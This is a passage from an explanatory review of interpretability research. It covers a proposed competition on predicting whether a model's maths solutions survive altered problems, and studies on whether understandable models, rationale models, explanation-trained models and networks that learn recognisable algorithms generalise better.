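*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to test the same idea on much harder problems. Teams would predict whether a model that solves a problem would also solve altered versions of it. The competition would accompany the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), an annual contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level mathematics.

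For each problem, mathematicians write the solution as a short program whose inputs can vary. The organisers use these programs to generate new versions, then reword them, rename the variables, or add typing errors or irrelevant information. In their examples, GPT-5.2's accuracy on one problem fell from 100% to 60% after rewording, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on another fell from 60% to 30% after typing errors. A submission receives a problem X, a model M that solves it and a type of change Δ, and has to output one of two labels:

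- 0 if M fails on most of the versions that Δ produces
- 1 otherwise

By this definition, a model that fails on a third of the versions still counts as robust. The pre-launch description on the competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, is stricter and requires a robust model to pass every check. The organisers plan to leave out unclear cases, so the contest should be somewhat easier than making the same judgement in practice.

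The plan is to use 180 problems, half of them unpublished, and at least eight models. This would give about 1,200 labelled cases for training and 240 for the final test. A separate track covers models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for methods such as sparse autoencoders that take a lot of compute to train on large models.

The organisers tried two baselines on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right in 58.37% of cases (±7.5), and a classifier that used signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right in 69.23% (±10.13). Guessing would score 50%. The margins are wide, and both results come from a small sample and one model, but the ranking is consistent with the physics study, where a probe had no clear advantage over a well-chosen measure of uncertainty.

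The contest may not show whether internals are needed. Teams can use any statistic of a model's behaviour as well as its activations, and each submission gets an hour per problem on eight GPUs. A team could apparently reword each problem, rerun the model and count how often the answer changes, which would be behavioural testing without using internals. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to tell robust from brittle solutions, but they call this an assumption.

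The proposal schedules the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026, before a workshop later that month. Web and news searches in early December found no final results.

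## Whether understandable models generalise better

The methods described so far examine models that people can't follow directly. A developer could instead train an understandable model, such as a short rule list, and simply read how it decides. The fourth claim for interpretability is that such models also generalise better, meaning that they do better on data outside the training set. People use this claim to mean at least three things:

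- Restricting training to understandable models improves results on new data.
- A model generalises better if it learns to give the reasons a person would give.
- A network generalises better once it has learned an algorithm that researchers can recognise.

Evidence for one of these is only weak evidence for the others. It also matters whether the new data comes from the same source as the training data.

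### What a restriction costs and saves

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses the effect of restricting training to understandable models, without defining what makes a model understandable. It assumes only that someone can divide the set of models under consideration, H, into an understandable subset, H_I, and the rest, without looking at the training data. Training then picks the model with the fewest errors on the training examples, either from all of H or only from H_I.

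The error of the chosen model h on new examples has two parts:

R(h) = R*(H) + [R(h) − R*(H)]

Here R(h) is the probability that h mislabels a new example, and R*(H) is that probability for the best model in H. The first term, R*(H), is the approximation error, which would remain even with unlimited training data. The term in brackets is the estimation error, which arises because the model that best fits a limited training sample may not be the best model in H.

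Restricting training to H_I can't lower the approximation error, because the best model in H_I is also in H. It can lower the estimation error, because a smaller set contains fewer models that fit the sample by luck. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimation error is at most a constant times

√((C + log(1/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of training examples. C is the VC dimension, the size of the largest group of examples that the models in the set can label in every possible way.

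Suppose the hotel company wants to classify reviews. The best short rule list would be wrong on 10% of new reviews, and the best model of any kind on 4%. If the estimation error is proportional to √(C/m), and C is 25 times as large for the full set of models, then the full set's estimation error is five times as large. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Rule lists only | All models |
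|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 10% | 4% |
| Estimation error with 200 reviews | 3% | 15% |
| **Total with 200 reviews** | **13%** | **19%** |
| Estimation error with 20,000 reviews | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| **Total with 20,000 reviews** | **10.3%** | **5.5%** |

The restriction reduces total error with 200 reviews but nearly doubles it with 20,000. With 800 reviews, both approaches are wrong 11.5% of the time.

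A simulation by Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, shows both kinds of error. The outcome depended partly on the product of two inputs. A linear model can't represent a product, and it had large errors on both the training and test data. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had small errors on the training data and much larger ones on the test data. A support vector machine, which is no easier to understand than the forest, did best of the three. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) reports a case where some restriction helped. Putting three simple rules in front of an opaque model raised its accuracy on held-out records of criminal defendants.

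The small-data case is probably weaker for text than the table suggests. The formula gives an upper limit on error, and Dziugaite and colleagues note that a particular model's error may be much lower. Language models also learn a great deal from unlabelled text before any training on labelled examples. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned a language model with hundreds of millions of parameters on only 1,000 SNLI pairs. It labelled 84.6% of the test pairs correctly, whereas a rule list could hardly learn the task from so few examples.

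Understandable models can also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules that join three lists of conditions with "or". A rule for hotel reviews might classify a review as a complaint if it contains "dirty" and "room", or "rude" and "staff", or "cold" and "breakfast". No fast algorithm can learn rules of this form in general, unless a widely accepted conjecture in computer science is false. Fast algorithms can learn the same rules when they are written as one long list of conditions joined by "and". The hotel rule then has eight conditions, such as "the review contains 'dirty', 'rude' or 'cold'". This version gives the same answers, but it is harder to read and takes more training examples to learn.

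All of this assumes that the training data and the new data come from one source. For data from a second source, on which the probability of error is R′(h), the error has a third part:

R′(h) = R*(H) + [R(h) − R*(H)] + [R′(h) − R(h)]

The theory sets no limit on the third part. For model A, the hotel classifier that checks only for the word "friend", the first two parts add up to 5%, but the third is 45%. The third part is zero for model B, which uses what guests wrote about their stay. The theory therefore can't show whether understandable models are less brittle.

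### What the LIME paper measured

In their 2016 LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether explanations help people choose the better of two models and improve the worse one. They did not compare how well understandable and opaque models generalise, and neither of their newsgroup classifiers was understandable. Dziugaite and colleagues nevertheless credit the paper with the finding that more interpretable models generalise better.

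In a simulation in the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features that were linked to the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then looked for pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points. A simulated user read some explanations, distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. This user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a simpler explanation method.

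The paper supports the claim that explanations can reveal which model will generalise better. It doesn't show that understandable models generalise better, because the two forests in each pair were equally hard to read.

### Rudin's argument against the trade-off

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) rejects the common belief that understandable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. On data from a Florida county, a list of three rules predicted whether defendants would be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that uses more than 130 factors. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it is little evidence that simple rules can compete with machine learning, but Rudin reports that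 standard machine-learning methods were no more accurate on this task.

A second argument is that understandable models help people find and fix problems in their data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including the free text of repair tickets. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and reprocessing it. The understandable models led to better predictions only because people acted on what they read. The workers who improved the newsgroup classifier by deleting words did much the same with explanations of an opaque model.

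Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate understandable models in many fields. The Rashomon set of a dataset contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

{f : error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε}

where ε is the loss of accuracy that someone is willing to accept. A limited amount of data often leaves many different models almost tied. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model too. Very different algorithms often do about equally well on the same dataset, which suggests that such sets are often large. Rudin presents this as a conjecture, and finding the simple model may take a lot of computation even where one exists.

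The argument supports the view that an understandable model need not be less accurate, but gives no reason to expect it to be more accurate. It also concerns accuracy on only one source of data. Models that are equally accurate on that source can differ greatly on others, as McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT did on HANS.

### A rule that is easy to read and brittle

Model A's one-word rule is very easy to understand. Models A and B have the same test accuracy, so they belong to the same Rashomon set, and a method that prefers simple models would choose A.

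Rudin describes an algorithm, CORELS, that searches for the rule list with the lowest value of

(share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Model A has one rule and is wrong on 5% of the reviews, so its value is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06. Suppose model B's behaviour takes 20 rules to write down. Its value is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, and even a perfect list of 20 rules would have a value of 0.20. The algorithm would choose model A, which fails on the second booking site.

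Real datasets contain many such rules, including the word cues in SNLI. Ross and colleagues found that even "sleeping" and "cat" were cues for contradiction. The rule that a hypothesis containing "nobody" contradicts its premise is easy to understand, but it fails when the premise is "The beach is empty" and the hypothesis is "Nobody is on the beach".

An understandable rule does have an advantage, because people can reject it before the model is in use if they know enough to judge it. Most people would reject the word "friend" as the only sign of a good hotel, but few could judge whether a word like "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review.

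### Comparisons on text from one source

Text suits simple models less well than the structured data Rudin mainly had in mind, because a word's meaning depends on the words around it. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) compared simple and complex models on Amazon reviews. The models predicted ratings of one to five stars for four types of product, with 10,000 reviews per type. Each rating was equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy over the four types.

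| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| VADER, a fixed list of words with sentiment scores | 28.4% |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 50.5% |
| Neural network on weighted word counts | 50.8% |
| BERT | 54.6% |
| Logistic regression on word counts and BERT's rating | 55.4% |

Given the same word counts, the linear model did as well as the neural network. BERT, which reads words in context, was about four points better, though it also had the advantage of earlier training on product reviews. A simple model that used BERT's output did best, but nobody can follow BERT's part of the calculation.

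The word list, the easiest of these models to understand, did far worse than the others. Its makers designed it for social media, whereas the other models had all learned from product reviews, the kind of text used in the test. Its low score is therefore partly a failure under distribution shift. But because only the word list faced that shift, the result is a poor test of whether understandable models generalise better.

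Logistic regression is only loosely understandable in this setting. It has a weight for each word and each rating. A person can look up any weight but can't keep thousands in mind. Molnar and colleagues make the same point about linear models with many features.

Simple methods did better in a study of college admissions essays. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, tried to predict the SAT scores of almost 60,000 applicants from their essays. The older approach represented each applicant's essays as a mixture of 70 topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) and fitted a linear regression. It explained 48.6% of the variation in scores (R²). Replacing the regression with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, raised this to 49.5% but made the typical error slightly larger. The other methods, including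 networks that read the essays word by word and several based on word embeddings, explained between 5% and 44%.

The lowest figure, 5%, also came from a linear regression on topics, but a newer method had found these topics by grouping essays with similar BERT representations. The best and worst results came from methods whose last step was equally easy to read, so readability doesn't explain the ranking. How well the topics captured what distinguishes the essays seems to have mattered more. The researchers ran these analyses in 2020, before today's language models existed, and tested every method on essays from the same applicant pool.

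### Comparisons under distribution shift

*Rethinking GA²Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an additive model with LightGBM, a strong method that combines many decision trees, on tables of numbers rather than text. An additive model fits one curve for each input and adds up the curves' values to get its prediction. The version in this study also adds a surface for each pair of inputs.

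To create a shift, the researchers removed a connected region from each dataset and used it as the test set. They used a search procedure to look for regions that simple models trained on the remaining data could not predict. They then dropped datasets where both models failed or where the shift did no harm, which left 22. R² fell less for the additive model than for LightGBM on 18 of them. The additive model's advantage averaged 0.25, but more than half of that came from two datasets, and the median was about 0.12.

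The result is good evidence that the choice of model matters when new data falls in a gap between old data, but weaker evidence that being understandable helps. Dimitriadis and colleagues attribute the advantage to smoothness, since a smooth curve can continue sensibly across a gap. A smooth model that nobody could understand might do as well. The additive model is also hard to understand when there are many inputs, because 20 inputs give 190 surfaces.

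The study deliberately leaves out the kind of shift that exposes shortcuts. In all its datasets, the relation between inputs and outcome was the same in the test region as elsewhere. In the hotel example, that relation changes when "friend" stops predicting praise, and smooth curves would not protect a model against that change.

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) reports another favourable result outside text. The researchers made small changes to music recordings to mislead models that rate the emotion in them. An understandable model tended to make much smaller errors on the altered recordings than two opaque ones. Training the opaque models on altered recordings also made them clearly more robust, so a developer who expects such attacks could do that instead.

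### Models that select their evidence

On text, the closest comparison involves models that are only partly understandable. A rationale model has two networks. The first, R, selects part of the text, and the second, C, makes the prediction from that part alone:

z = R(x), prediction = C(z ⊙ x)

Here x is the text and z is a list of ones and zeros marking which words or sentences to keep. A reader can see exactly what evidence the second network received, but not how the network used it. Because the first network can discard irrelevant text, such text might also be less likely to change the model's prediction.

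In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this by adding a misleading sentence to each test text. For example, they added "Jason Bourne was unmarried" to a passage supporting the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, and "The tea looks horrible" to a favourable beer review. None of the additions changed the right answer. Every model was built from BERT. The last column gives results for rationale models that also learned from examples of which sentences to select. Scores are accuracy for most of these tasks and F1 for the short-answer questions.

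| Task | Ordinary model | Rationale model | With marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 90.2 → 81.4 |
| Yes/no questions | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 68.7 → 63.7 |
| Short-answer questions | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 86.5 → 56.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | not tested |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | not tested |

Chen and colleagues conclude that rationale models are generally more robust on four of the five tasks, because their scores fell less when the texts were altered. This measure somewhat overstates their advantage, since they started lower on three of the four. Their scores on the altered texts were clearly higher for claim checking and beer reviews, about equal for yes/no questions, and slightly lower for short-answer questions.

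The hotel reviews show how selection can fail. The models had to judge cleanliness, and when the researchers added a sentence saying that a car was dirty or clean, the first network selected the adjective 98.5% of the time. It had learned to select words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. The second network received only that word, so it lacked the context that could have corrected the mistake. Most readers would think the selected word was a good reason, and they could discover the error only by going back to the full review.

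Training on marked sentences made the models less robust, even though people had chosen those sentences as the right evidence for two of the three tasks. When the misleading sentence was placed at the start in the claim-checking experiment, the model trained on marked sentences selected it in 88% of cases, compared with 56% for the model that had learned to select without them. The misleading sentences share many words with the claim, so the marked examples may have taught the model the shortcut of selecting any sentence that resembles the claim.

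Chen and colleagues got better results by inserting two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and training the first network to leave them out. Accuracy on the altered claims rose from 82.6% to 87.0% for the plain rationale model and from 81.4% to 86.1% for the one with marked sentences. An ordinary model that received the same training gained only 1.6 points. Selecting evidence therefore seems to help when a model has learned what to ignore, even if its selections are no more like those a person would make.

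### Models that write explanations

A model can also learn to explain its answers in ordinary sentences. Ross and colleagues tested whether this makes models rely less on shortcuts. They trained more than 700 models, based on six pretrained language models, to answer NLI or common-sense questions. Some learned only from the answers, while others also learned from human-written examples to give an explanation after the answer.

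The explanations often helped on NLI when there was little training data. The table gives results for one model, BART-large, trained on 1,000 SNLI pairs. "Hard pairs" are test pairs for which the words linked to a label in training point to the wrong answer. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their pairs.

| Test | Labels only | Change with explanations | Change with shuffled explanations |
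|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test pairs | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Hard pairs | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |

Matching explanations helped but shuffled ones mostly didn't, so the model was learning something from the explanations' content. The gains were small, though, and the model still performed at about chance on HANS.

With more data, the benefit tended to disappear or reverse. Most BART and GPT-2 models did worse on the hard pairs when they also learned to explain, though BART-large did not. The largest models in each family generally gained more or lost less. Results on common-sense questions were less consistent and depended on the type of explanation. For BART-large trained on 1,000 examples, explanations of why the right answer was right raised accuracy by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1.

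These models wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation could affect an answer only through what the model had learned in training. Current reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the experiment doesn't test whether that makes them more robust. The experiment shows that a model can learn to give human reasons and still come to rely more on shortcuts.

Training a classifier to rely on the words that people mark as reasons has had better results. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that a hate-speech classifier trained this way lost 0.8% in accuracy on its own test set and gained 0.47% on tweets from another collection. Both changes are tiny. ER-TEST found larger gains with a similar approach, but Ferreira and colleagues' results suggest that such gains need not come from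 human-like reasoning.

### Networks that learn a recognisable algorithm

The best-known evidence about learned algorithms comes from arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs. The network first memorised these pairs and failed on the others. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

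Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It treats the numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding means turning through an angle and 113 steps bring it back to the start. For inputs a and b, the score of each possible answer c is roughly a sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, because 120 − 7 is exactly 113. With k = 1, the wrong answer 8 gets a term of 0.998, which is almost as high. With k = 52, the same wrong answer gets −0.97. Adding terms with different values of k therefore makes the right answer stand out.

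Unlike memorised answers, this algorithm works for every pair, including those the network has not seen. The researchers also saw the algorithm forming well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came when the network, which was trained with a penalty on large weights, lost its memorised answers. This is strong evidence that the network generalised because it learned this algorithm.

This result is weaker evidence that recognisable algorithms protect against brittleness. The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, and the training pairs were a random sample of them, so the network was never tested on an unfamiliar kind of input. Researchers also recognised the algorithm only after a long analysis, and the network would have generalised just as well without that analysis.

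When training data fits more than one algorithm, knowing which one a network has learned can help predict its behaviour, but that algorithm may still be the wrong one. In the bracket experiment by Li and colleagues, a network that had learned only to count brackets was as understandable as one that checked their nesting.

A network can also apply a good algorithm to familiar inputs but not to others. Huang and colleagues saw this in how a Llama model checks prices, and Gurnee and colleagues saw it in how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters.
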